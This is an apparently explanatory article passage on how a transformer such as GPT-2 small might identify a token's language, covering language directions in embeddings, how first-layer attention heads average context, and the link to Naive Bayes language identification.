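# Language identification inside a transformer: how early attention heads could detect a token's language from its neighbours

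## The task and the parts of a transformer that matter for it

The word "die" is a definite article in German and a verb in English. A language model, a program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text, needs to predict different words after each. A noun or an adjective usually follows the German word ("die Frau", "die alte Stadt"), while "of", "in" or a full stop often follows the English one. The two words are spelled the same, so only the surrounding text can distinguish them. A noun such as "Tür" is likely after "Er öffnete die" but not after "nobody wants to die".

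Language identification is the task of determining which language a text, or part of a text, belongs to. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (Jauhiainen, Lui and colleagues, 2018) traces programs for it back to 1965, when the statistician Mustonen used a computer to sort single words into English, Swedish and Finnish with 76% accuracy. Mustonen's program had a list of languages and labelled examples to learn from, but a language model normally has neither. It is trained only to predict text, so if it can tell German from English, it developed that ability because doing so improved its predictions.

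The units it predicts are tokens: words, word pieces or character sequences that the model treats as one unit of text. A multilingual model uses one vocabulary of tokens for all its languages, and the overlap is large. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, paired English with six other languages and ranked the tokens that both languages of a pair used by how similar their meanings were. The less similar half made up as much as 80% of the text, the more similar half only 10–20%. (This is a relative ranking, so the less similar half is not all "die"s. A two-letter word fragment hardly has a meaning to compare.)

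Whole words that mislead in this way are less common. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists 511 false friends between Dutch and English, words with the same spelling and different meanings, against 2,806 words that share both. Only 4% of the false friends change word class between the languages, including "met" and "toe", which are function words in Dutch and content words in English. "Die" changes in the same way. It is a good test case because a mistake about its language spoils both the grammar and the meaning of the next prediction.

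### From token to residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a fixed vector that takes no account of context. "Die" therefore enters the model as the same vector in a German novel and in an English obituary. GPT-2 small, a much-dissected model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and gives each a vector of 768 numbers. It also adds a vector for the position, which comes from a learned table of 1,024 rows, as *Simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* describes. So the starting vector at position $i$, where token $t_i$ stands, is

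$$x_i = E[t_i] + p_i.$$

Many newer models bring in position inside the attention computation instead, and there the starting vector is the embedding alone.

From here on, each position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel. Layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer adds stays there until another removes it. Evidence about language in the embedding of "die" can therefore remain in the vector when a layer adds evidence from other words, and a later layer can read their sum.

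A layer has two parts that write to the stream. The attention heads come first, and they are the only components that move information between positions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It consists of neurons (3,072 of them in each layer of GPT-2 small), and each neuron $k$ computes one number,

$$a_k = \phi(w_k \cdot \bar{x}_i + b_k),$$

and adds a fixed output vector to the stream in proportion to it. The weights $w_k$ define what the neuron responds to, $b_k$ shifts its threshold, and $\phi$ is a curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. A neuron can thus act as a soft yes-or-no test on a weighted sum.

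The bar on $\bar{x}_i$ stands for layer normalisation. Before a head or neuron reads the stream, the model takes a copy, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned weights and biases. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this step aside because everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division matters a little here because it makes the strength of any signal depend on the size of the rest of the vector.

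### Where a head reads and what it writes

At position $i$, an attention head gives every position $j$ up to and including $i$ a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights are positive and sum to one, and together they form the attention pattern. The head's output is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \bar{x}_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\bar{x}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \bar{x}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

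where $d$ is the internal width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small, and the softmax turns a list of scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this formula separates into two parts. The query-key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which tokens the head attends to. The value-output circuit, the product $W_O W_V$, determines what the head adds at the current position when it attends to a given token. A head could attend to the right words and still be useless for language identification, because its value-output circuit compresses 768 dimensions to 64 and may discard the ones that separate German from English. A head could also preserve those dimensions but attend to the wrong words.

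To study the value-output circuit by itself, one can run the model once, record the attention pattern, and hold it fixed. The head's output is then a weighted average of separate contributions, one from each token it reads, with no interaction between them. In the real model the pattern depends on the tokens, so this method can break down a head's output on a text the model has already processed, but it cannot predict the output on a new text unless the pattern varies little from text to text.

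An attention head in the first layer has no output from earlier layers to read, so all it can get from a neighbouring token is that token's embedding and, in models like GPT-2, its position.

### How a statistical identifier adds up evidence

The standard statistical method has much the same shape. Take two languages, $G$ for German and $N$ for English, and a text of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each language as its prior probability times the probability of the text in that language, divided by a constant that is the same for both. In the ratio of the two the constant cancels. Now assume that, once the language is fixed, tokens occur independently of one another. The probability of the text becomes a product over tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

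$$\log \frac{P(G \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)}{P(N \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)} = \log \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(t_j \mid G)}{P(t_j \mid N)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of German against English, positive when German is more probable. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before any token is seen. Each later term is one token's log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more frequent the token is in German than in English. This is Naive Bayes, called naive because it assumes that tokens are independent. Real text constantly violates this assumption. After "Vereinigten", the word "Staaten" is so predictable that it adds little evidence, yet the formula counts it in full. The totals are therefore overconfident, though they usually still point to the right language.

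Summing weighted evidence from every token identifies a language from very little text far better than looking for strings thought to occur only in that language. Dunning (1998), in *Finding Structure in Text, Genome and Other Symbolic Sequences*, lists such strings that people had seriously proposed, including "mh" for Gaelic, which also occurs in the English word "farmhouse". Dunning's classifier, which used a likelihood score related to such a weighted sum on short character sequences, told English from Spanish with about 92% accuracy from 20 bytes (three or four words) and about 99.9% from 500 bytes.

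The method also works with the tokens of language models. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, built a Naive Bayes identifier that uses one table of token probabilities per language and treats all languages as equally likely at the start. On a test with 1,940 language labels, it scored 0.933 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and counts every language equally. With the vocabularies of three existing language models, it scored between 0.904 and 0.912. Token frequencies therefore carry nearly enough information to identify a language without word order. Unlike a transformer, which receives each string already split into tokens in a single way, the identifier may split the same string differently for each candidate language.

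Labelling one ambiguous word inside a text is a slightly different problem, and older systems solved it by using the words around it. Jauhiainen and colleagues describe a Naive Bayes classifier that used the language labels of surrounding words to label the ambiguous ones. A system by Stensby and colleagues processed a document word by word and kept a running record in which earlier words gradually counted for less. It reached 96.0% accuracy on ten-word sentences in three languages.

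### The hypothesis

The proposal is that a transformer does something close to this with embeddings, attention heads and neurons. The proposal has three steps, and any one of them could be wrong even if the other two are right.

The claim about a token's own signal is that embeddings vary along a language direction, a direction in the model's vector space along which German text differs from English text. A token's position along it would reflect how much more common the token is in one language than in the other. "Straße" should lie well to one side, "the" well to the other, and "die" somewhere between. The claim fails if a direction that separates one set of tokens does not separate new ones, or if it tracks something that is merely correlated with language. Dunning warned that language identifiers easily pick up the subject of a text when subject and language go together, and trained and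 tested on translations of the same documents to prevent this.

The next step is transport, in which early attention heads average the own signals of many recent tokens and their value-output circuits write the result, the context signal, at the current position. Some transport must occur, because "Er öffnete" can affect the vector at "die" only through attention. The hypothesis adds that the relevant heads are early and broad. A plausible rival is that the model uses heads that read only the previous one or two tokens. Pairs such as "to die" and "für die" are nearly unambiguous, and a model could learn thousands of them this way, without a broad average or any representation of German as such. The transport step is false if the model relies on narrow heads instead, or if the broad heads' value-output circuits lose the language direction.

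In the last step, neurons or later heads read the context signal together with the token's own signal and respond to the total. This claim is false if changing the context signal at "die" doesn't change how the model treats the word. The stricter claim that the two signals add like log-odds could be false even if the rest is true, for instance if a strong context overrode the token's own signal. A mismatch also needs explaining, because attention averages evidence while Naive Bayes sums it. Dividing a sum by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking of the languages, as Jauhiainen and colleagues note, but it discards information about how much text the ranking is based on.

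*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) comes closest to a published account of transport and combination. In GPT-2 small, six first-layer heads with broad attention together approximate a linear summary of the surrounding text, and first-layer neurons respond to that summary. One of these neurons separates Commonwealth from American English. A post on the same six heads, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, lists language among the features such a summary could reveal and mentions a neuron for Spanish text. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes the tokens' contributions to the Commonwealth/American neuron as "a kind of Naive Bayes classification". All this work concerns one small model of mostly English text. It does not cover a token like "die", whose own signal may conflict with its context, so the three-step chain is still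 a hypothesis for that case.

### Ways to check, and a mechanism not to confuse with this one

Researchers mostly use three tools to test claims of this kind. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as language, from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero or an average value to see what depends on it. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another, such as from a run on German text into a run on English text, and measure how the predictions change.

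All three can also find components that deal with the language a model should write rather than the language it reads. The two are the same in ordinary running text but differ in translation. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families prompts with five example translations, then a corrupted version with the example answers in various wrong languages. Patching showed that fewer than 1% of the heads contributed markedly to restoring the right next token. Ablating the heads that carried the target language left the models unable to translate into it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports something similar for a model that answers questions about images. Patching 16 heads in layers 19 to 35 with activations from a question in another language switched the answer to that language in 95.3% of cases on one task and 87.6% on another. Patching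 the lowest-ranked heads had practically no effect.

These output-language heads affect which language the model writes, so finding them is not evidence that early heads recognise the language of the input. The two mechanisms are probably connected, though. Lasnier and colleagues located the heads using example prompts that do not name the target language, so the model has to infer it from the example answers, which requires some recognition. (For the ablations, they used an instruction that names the language.) If the prompt does not name the language, an ablation that makes the model answer in the wrong one may have damaged either mechanism. An experiment on recognition therefore needs a measure that does not depend on the language of the answer.

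## What a token's own embedding says about its language

The embedding of "die" is its row in the model's embedding table. Training adjusted that row a little each time the word appeared in German or English text, and any evidence about language in the row comes from those adjustments. For the hypothesis to hold, this evidence must lie along a direction, so that a head or neuron can detect it with a weighted sum. Most published measurements do not test this, because they use vectors to which attention has already added context.

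### Building a language direction

The simplest construction subtracts one mean vector from another. Take a large sample of text in each language, look up the embedding of every token in it, and average within each language. If $P(t \mid G)$ is the share of German tokens that are $t$, the difference between the German and English means is

$$v = \mu_G - \mu_N = \sum_t \big[P(t \mid G) - P(t \mid N)\big]\, E[t].$$

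A token that is equally common in both languages drops out of the sum, while "und" and "the" contribute heavily. The score of a token is its projection onto this direction, measured from the midpoint between the means:

$$s(t) = v \cdot \left(E[t] - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_G + \mu_N)\right).$$

It is positive when the embedding is closer to the German mean than to the English one. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) computed means of this kind for 88 languages, using up to 262,000 token vectors for each. They used XLM-R, which was trained to fill in hidden words in 100 languages. At layer zero, their vectors were plain embeddings.

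A linear probe instead gets its direction by learning weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot E[t] + b$ a good estimate of the log-odds of German against English. Suppose each language's embeddings form a bell-shaped cloud, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The best weights are then $w = \Sigma^{-1} v$. This makes the probe rely less than the plain difference of means $v$ on dimensions in which embeddings vary a lot for other reasons, such as part of speech. But a probe has hundreds of weights and can fit chance patterns in its training tokens, so its accuracy has to be measured on other tokens.

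A probe also needs labels, and many tokens have no single correct one. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, give the example of "war", an English noun and a German verb. A graded target, such as the log-likelihood ratio from Naive Bayes, suits these tokens better. Regressing this ratio on the embeddings would show how well they predict it. Meister and colleagues gave tokens that never occurred in one of the samples a small floor probability, but its logarithm fell by about 2 for every tenfold increase in training text. A Thai token absent from both the German and English samples would then seem more likely in whichever language had the smaller sample. Capping the floor at one shared value largely removed the problem.

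### Two languages and many

The means of two languages differ along a single line, those of three can span a plane, and those of $n$ can span up to $n-1$ dimensions, because their deviations from the overall mean sum to zero. On an English–German axis, French text might land near the middle, where commas and digits also land. Chang and colleagues therefore used linear discriminant analysis, which finds axes along which groups lie far apart relative to the spread within each group. For 88 languages it yields up to 87 axes. A multilingual probe, like the one in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), instead computes one score per language. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so again only $n-1$ scores are independent.

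### Which tokens are informative

A Thai letter is nearly enough to identify a token's language, but a Devanagari letter could belong to Hindi, Marathi, Nepali or several other languages. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from sentence-averaged vectors in Llama 3.2 1B, a small multilingual model. With first-layer vectors, the classifier's F1 score was 1.00 for Thai but 0.74 for Hindi, which it confused with other languages in the same script.

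Within the Latin script, accents narrow down which language a token could belong to, and removing one can make a word look like it belongs to another language, as when "für" becomes the English "fur". In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Llama and Gemma models that respond selectively to particular languages. They rewrote Hindi text in Latin letters, with and without diacritics. The original and the two rewritten versions activated largely different sets of these neurons, although the words were the same. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the sets much less. Both results are consistent with a signal that comes from individual tokens and their frequencies, though the neurons are in the models' layers, not the embedding table.

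Function words such as "und" and "of" supply much of the evidence in ordinary text because they are very frequent in one language and rare in the other. The same is true of "die", although it is a word in both languages. If, for example, it makes up 2% of German tokens and 0.01% of English ones, it is 200 times as frequent in German, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 5.3 in German's favour. An ambiguous token can therefore still favour one language, and with these numbers an English context would have to outweigh strong evidence for German from the token itself.

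Most other word pieces occur in both languages. In the web-mined text that Kallini and colleagues used, English and German shared 75,922 of 91,088 distinct tokens. The shared tokens made up 97% of the English text and 99% of the German. These figures overstate the real overlap, since one German quotation on an English page is enough to make a token count as shared. By the same count, English and Chinese share 68% of their tokens. Whether a token ever occurs in a language is therefore poor evidence of the token's language, but how often it occurs there can be good evidence. Small differences in frequency add up even between varieties of one language. Meister and colleagues' identifier scored 0.835 out of 1 on British and American English.

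The embeddings of digits and most punctuation carry almost no information about language. Exceptions include "¿". Chang and colleagues counted 945 tokens that occur at least once per million in 90% or more of the languages they studied, mostly punctuation, numbers and strings of one or two Latin letters. International names like "Nike" are nearly as uninformative, while "Müller" is some evidence of German.

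Some tokenizers, including GPT-2's, split characters that have no token of their own into single bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, "ü", "é" and "ñ" all begin with the byte C3, which indicates an accented Latin letter but not which one. Thai and Devanagari letters take three bytes, and both begin with E0. The second byte differs between the two scripts, but it also appears in many unrelated characters, so it identifies the script only in combination with the first. When text is split into single bytes, the model therefore needs attention to combine them even to recognise the script.

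### Measurements on embedding tables

Wen-Yi and Mimno compared the embedding tables of XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL, another model trained on about a hundred languages, without running any text through either model. They gave each token a Unicode category, which was its writing system if it consisted mainly of letters, or otherwise a class such as numbers or punctuation. For each category, they trained a logistic regression on a balanced set of tokens to predict from a token's embedding whether it belonged to that category. On tokens not used in training, average accuracy was 99.2% for XLM-R-XL and 93.3% for mT5-XL, where guessing would give 50%.

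So embeddings contain a strong linear signal for script. But the experiment cannot show a direction for German, because English, German and Swahili all fall into the Latin category. Nearest neighbours give stronger hints about language. In XLM-R-XL, the neighbours of the Swedish word "när" ("when") are mostly other Swedish words, such as "också" ("also"). In mT5-XL they include "when", "cuando" and "quando". A token's 50 nearest neighbours covered 1.64 script categories on average in XLM-R-XL and 7.61 in mT5-XL. XLM-R-XL thus arranges its vocabulary largely by language and mT5-XL largely by meaning, and Wen-Yi and Mimno could not determine why. A finding about one model's embeddings may not hold for another's, and neither of these models was trained simply to predict the next token.

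There is less evidence from newer next-token models. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which covers six models, reports probe accuracies above 90% at every layer except the embedding layer. The lower accuracy there could come from weak language signals in the embeddings, or from probing tokens that have no language signal of their own, such as full stops.

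*Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) describes a design in which each language has its own tokenizer and the model adds a language vector to every token's embedding. This guarantees that the embedding has a language direction, even for a token that several languages use.

A better test on an ordinary model would regress the log-likelihood ratios on the embeddings and check the predictions on whole word families held out of the fit, so that "Straße" cannot help predict "Straßen". It would also compare tokens of similar overall frequency. German word pieces are mostly rare in GPT-2's mostly English training text, so a supposed German direction might only separate rare tokens from common ones.

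One can also inspect a candidate direction by multiplying it by the embedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) used this method to interpret GPT-2's weights as lists of tokens. A good German direction should rank "und" and "nicht" highly. If the top tokens are all German cities, the direction tracks Germany as a subject rather than the German language.

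### How related languages are arranged

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so script cannot explain the results. The directions come from the model's output (unembedding) table, which holds one vector $\gamma(t)$ per token. The model scores each next token by multiplying its vector with the final residual stream state. Dar and colleagues note that GPT-2 uses one table for input and output. Qwen3-4B does too, so its results are directly relevant to input embeddings. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B have separate tables, so a direction in the output table may have no counterpart in the input table.

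For each of the 28 pairs of languages, Marinov and colleagues collected word translations that are single tokens in both languages, subtracted one vector from the other, and averaged the differences. Comparing translations keeps meaning roughly constant, whereas averaging over running text does not. They then left out one word pair at a time and projected its difference onto the direction estimated from the rest. The projections averaged about zero for random word pairs and were mostly well above zero for translations. The effect was clear for English and French and weaker for Dutch and Swedish.

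To compare directions with one another, they replaced the ordinary dot product with a covariance-adjusted one,

$$\langle a, b \rangle = a^{\top} \Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\, b,$$

where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is much the same correction that a probe makes. Take two directions, $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (3, -1)$. By the ordinary dot product they look alike, with a cosine of 0.8. But if the vocabulary has variance 9 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, the adjusted product is $9/9 - 1/1 = 0$. The resemblance came entirely from a dimension in which all tokens vary a lot.

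Under this measure, most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, such as English–French and German–Spanish. If all eight languages were equally far apart, geometry alone would make those two contrasts exactly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues also note that near-orthogonality can arise in high-dimensional spaces after this kind of adjustment. Deviations from orthogonality are more informative because they follow linguistic similarity. For example, the Italian–Portuguese direction partly separates French from Spanish Wikipedia text, though it involves neither language.

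Within each family, the four languages formed a rough tetrahedron, with one language at each corner and similar languages closer together. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is weak evidence. It matters more that the Germanic tetrahedron was nearly perpendicular to the direction for Germanic as a whole, so a vector can move from German towards Dutch and stay about equally Germanic.

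Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capitalisation, because German capitalises its nouns. A neuron reading along one of these German directions would therefore respond slightly to capitalised words in any language.

Marinov and colleagues also added the directions to the model's internal vectors, which shifted the log-odds of the next token towards the target language. Larger additions had larger effects, but control over generated text remained weak and depended on tokenisation and context. Part of the shift in log-odds follows from arithmetic, because the model computes its scores with the same unembedding vectors that define the contrasts. The experiment also tests which language a model writes, rather than how it recognises the language it reads.

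### Why a direction from a deeper layer may be missing from the table

The embedding of "die" is one vector, so any direction gives it the same score in German text as in English text. Once attention has added context, the two vectors differ, and some direction may separate them. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, where layers only add to the stream, the difference between the mean German vector and the mean English vector after layer $\ell$ is

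$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} \delta_m.$$

Here $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the mean embeddings, and $\delta_m$ is the difference between what layer $m$ writes on average in German text and in English text. $\delta_m$ need not point in the same direction as $\Delta_0$, because a layer can read evidence about language from one set of dimensions and write the result into another.

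Chang and colleagues found signs of such a change in XLM-R. The axes that separated languages in layer 8 separated them similarly from layer 3 to layer 11, a range that excludes the embeddings and the first two layers. Languages also clustered more by script in the early layers and by family in the middle ones.

Language means can also fail to carry over from one kind of text to another. Martins and Dunn took 70 strings that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and compared them with language means computed from European Parliament proceedings. In the first layer, 85% of the strings were closest to the Portuguese mean. In the last layer, none were, and two thirds were closest to the French mean, as were 97% of the strings that followed a clearly Portuguese sentence. The last-layer figures suggest that means from parliamentary speech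 don't transfer well to the test strings, which came from the news, though Martins and Dunn read their results as a bias towards Spanish.

A language direction is safest to use at the layer and on the kind of text it was estimated from. First-layer attention heads read normalised embeddings, so a direction that separates German from English well at layer 8 is not evidence that these heads have a language signal to copy between tokens.

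## Which neighbouring tokens early attention heads read

At "die" in "Er öffnete die", each of the twelve first-layer heads in GPT-2 small gives some attention weight to "Er", "öffnete" and any earlier tokens. A head that averages evidence about language should spread this weight over many tokens, and the weight should depend little on which tokens they are. One can check both properties largely from GPT-2's parameters, because the model adds a token vector to a position vector before attention begins.

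### Splitting attention into position and content

Fix the current position $i$. The head's query $q_i = W_Q \bar{x}_i$ is then fixed too, and only the position $j$ that the head reads still varies. Leave layer normalisation aside for a moment. The vector at $j$ is $E[t_j] + p_j$, so the attention score is the sum of a token term and a position term. The softmax exponentiates the score, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

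$$e^{s_{ij}} = c_i(t_j)\, r_{ij}, \qquad c_i(t_j) = e^{q_i^{\top} W_K E[t_j]/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad r_{ij} = e^{q_i^{\top} W_K\, p_j/\sqrt{d}}.$$

The content factor $c_i(t_j)$ depends on the token at $j$ and the position factor $r_{ij}$ on where it stands. Dividing the position factors by their sum gives the positional kernel, $\pi_{ij} = r_{ij} / \sum_{m \le i} r_{im}$. The attention pattern is then

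$$A_{ij} = \frac{\pi_{ij}\, c_i(t_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \pi_{im}\, c_i(t_m)}.$$

Gibson decomposes a head's attention pattern into a kernel and content factors. The kernel is the pattern the head would have if every token in the text were identical, and each token's content factor multiplies its kernel weight, raising or lowering it. If two tokens have equal kernel weight and content factors of 1.5 and 0.5, the first gets three times as much attention as the second.

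Layer normalisation spoils the clean split, because it divides $E[t_j] + p_j$ by a length that depends on both token and position. Gibson's solution is to estimate this length in two ways. With $D = 768$ dimensions, the key at position $j$ becomes

$$W_K \bar{x}_j \approx \sqrt{D}\,\frac{W_K(E[t_j] + p_i)}{|E[t_j] + p_i|} + \sqrt{D}\,\frac{W_K(p_j - p_i)}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}},$$

where $C$ is a typical length for a token embedding. The first term depends on the token but no longer on $j$, and the second depends on $j$ but not on the token. This works because position vectors change length slowly and are nearly orthogonal to token embeddings. The second estimate is the cruder one, since the true length varies by about 20% from token to token. Subtracting $p_i$ keeps that term small for nearby positions, which get most of the attention.

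On 100 web texts, the approximate attention patterns of the six heads that Gibson studied typically differed from the true ones by a total variation distance of 0.05, meaning that 5% of the attention was on the wrong positions. If each token had a language score from −1 for English to +1 for German, this error would change a head's average score by at most 0.1. A change that large would require all the misplaced attention to move from tokens scored −1 to tokens scored +1.

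Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the same scores without approximating layer normalisation. With $W = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, a vector $b$ that comes from the head's query bias, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation by which layer normalisation divides, the score before scaling is

$$\frac{E[t_i]^{\top} W E[t_j] + p_i^{\top} W p_j + p_i^{\top} W E[t_j] + E[t_i]^{\top} W p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^{\top} E[t_j] + b^{\top} p_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

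When each of the six terms was removed in turn, the attention pattern changed least for the two that mix a token with a position. This fits Gibson's observation that a head's kernel depends only weakly on the current token, so a head can be called broad or narrow without specifying whether that token is "die" or "the".

### The twelve heads

The first-layer heads of GPT-2 small fall into fairly distinct groups.

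| Heads | What they mostly read | What they could find at "die" |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | The previous five tokens or so | A short phrase, such as "für die" |
| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token | Another "die" |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Recent tokens, with weight decaying over about 50 | A sample of the surrounding text |
| 11 | Also distant tokens, but its role is unclear | Unclear |

Heads 1 and 5, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, are nearly useless for identifying the language. "Die" has the same embedding in every text, so a first-layer head that reads an earlier "die" gets no new information about the language. Head 10 also favours duplicates somewhat, but it attends fairly evenly to other tokens. In a German passage with many "die"s, part of its output would therefore repeat the current token's own signal instead of adding evidence from the context.

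Heads 3, 4 and 7 could distinguish "für die" from "to die", so they are natural candidates for the rival explanation, that the model recognises short phrases and never averages. But five tokens is a small sample. GPT-2 often splits German words into pieces, so five tokens may cover only two words, or a name and a comma. Attention in these heads also depends heavily on the particular tokens present. When Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and scored the whole vocabulary with the token-to-token term alone, the top two tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top tokens were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Heads like this are good at joining the pieces of a word or name, which researchers call detokenization.

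The six contextual heads are better suited to detecting language, because fifty tokens of ordinary prose nearly always include several function words, whatever the last few tokens are. Apart from head 11 and the duplicate finders, they are the only first-layer heads that reach more than about seven tokens back. If a first-layer neuron detects German at the end of a long list of surnames, its evidence very probably came through the contextual heads.

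A head that averages over many tokens reacts slowly to a change of language. If an English text switches to German, a head that weighted the last 50 tokens equally would need 25 German tokens before German made up half of its average. Local heads therefore provide better evidence of the language in a four-word German quotation.

A head with a broad kernel may also weight tokens by their content. Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token-to-token term ranks frequent predecessors of the current token above other tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored highest, at 0.88, but head 6, which is broad, scored 0.79, more than heads 4 (0.69) and 3 (0.63). The measure uses only the ranking, so head 6 may rank frequent predecessors higher and still give all tokens similar weight. Even so, the groups in the table are a better guide to how far back a head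 reads than to which tokens it weights most.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles, so a single label describes their function poorly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head also joins the pieces of long words ("interpret" and "ability") and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Researchers who tested it only on split words would have called it a detokenization head. A head that looks like a language detector on German and English sentences could also have other roles, and ablating it would disrupt all of them.

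### Why a broad head's denominator is stable

The denominator of the attention formula, $Z_i = \sum_m \pi_{im}\, c_i(t_m)$, makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens. A token with a large content factor increases $Z_i$ and so reduces the attention on all the others. If $Z_i$ were constant, each token's contribution would depend only on that token and its position, and the head would compute a plain weighted sum, which is close to Naive Bayes.

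To see when $Z_i$ is nearly constant, fix the current token and treat the earlier ones as independent draws from one distribution. Independent terms have variances that add, and multiplying a term by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. So

$$\operatorname{Var}(Z_i) = \operatorname{Var}(c) \sum_{j<i} \pi_{ij}^2.$$

For a head that reads $m$ tokens equally, the sum of squares is $1/m$, which is 0.02 for 50 tokens and 0.2 for five. If content factors average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the denominator typically varies by about 7% in the broad head and 22% in the narrow one. A broad head can therefore behave almost like a fixed average even when its content factors vary moderately among tokens. A narrow head does so only if its content factors barely vary, and those of heads 3, 4 and 7 vary far more than that.

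Words in real text are not drawn independently, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the current token halfway through GPT-2's maximum length. Each contextual head's values clustered around a common centre. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most, and programming texts produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

The likely cause is that these heads give more weight to some kinds of word than to others, although accounts of head 6 conflict. In the original description of the contextual heads, head 6 emphasises keywords, the words that carry a text's subject, and head 8 emphasises stopwords such as "the" and "of". In a later paper, Gibson describes heads 0, 6 and 8 as all emphasising stopwords to varying degrees. A Bible passage full of line breaks lowered the denominator of head 6 and raised that of head 8, so the two heads do seem to emphasise different tokens. Listing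 the content factors of common words in each head would show which kinds of word each one emphasises.

Head 8, which favours stopwords, might contribute more to language identification than head 6, which favours keywords, because stopwords are some of the best evidence of language, while keywords are more often names or topic words. This assumes that head 8 treats "und" as it treats "and", which is uncertain in a model trained mostly on English. Attention may also depend on a token's rarity. In head 7, Kamoda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between a token's frequency and the part of its score that does not depend on the current token, so rarer tokens tend to score higher. If the contextual heads share this tendency, a few German words in an English paragraph would get disproportionate attention because they are rare in GPT-2's training text.

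The variance formula also predicts stable denominators only within one kind of text. German prose, like code, has a different distribution of tokens from English prose, so its denominators may settle around different values. Gibson measured only English prose and code, so the German values are unknown. The effect would be limited, because the denominator scales the head's whole output. If it were 20% higher in German, the output would be a sixth smaller but would point in the same direction. A wrong constant can therefore change how much one head counts relative to another, but it cannot turn a head's evidence for German into evidence for English.

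### The start of a text

GPT-2 separates documents with a special end-of-text token, and researchers usually put one before the text they are studying. This token has a large content factor in the contextual heads. It takes much of these heads' attention for roughly the first 50 tokens, which leaves less for the words.

Kamoda and colleagues trace the effect to position instead. The first position vector varies much more across its dimensions than the others do, so layer normalisation divides it by a larger number. The raw position score at the start is negative, and this division brings it closer to zero, which gives the first position a high weight after exponentiation. As the text grows, the scores of nearby tokens overtake the first position's score. Both explanations may be right, since the end-of-text token and the first position normally coincide. Starting a text with an ordinary word,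 or moving the end-of-text token to the middle, would separate the token's effect from the position's.

This has a possible benefit for language identification. Take a flat kernel, give ordinary tokens a content factor of 1 and the start token a factor of $S$. After $n$ ordinary tokens, their combined share of the attention is

$$\frac{n}{n + S}.$$

With $S = 20$, that share is 20% after five tokens and 71% after 50. If reading the start token adds almost nothing to the residual stream, the context signal starts weak and grows as the text gets longer. Kamoda and colleagues cite a measurement from GPT-2 medium that supports this condition. The start token's value vector, which is what a head passes on when it reads that token, was 19.4 times smaller than average. The start token would then restore some of the information about text length that averaging discards. It is not known whether GPT-2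 uses this information when it weighs evidence about language.

### How local early layers are

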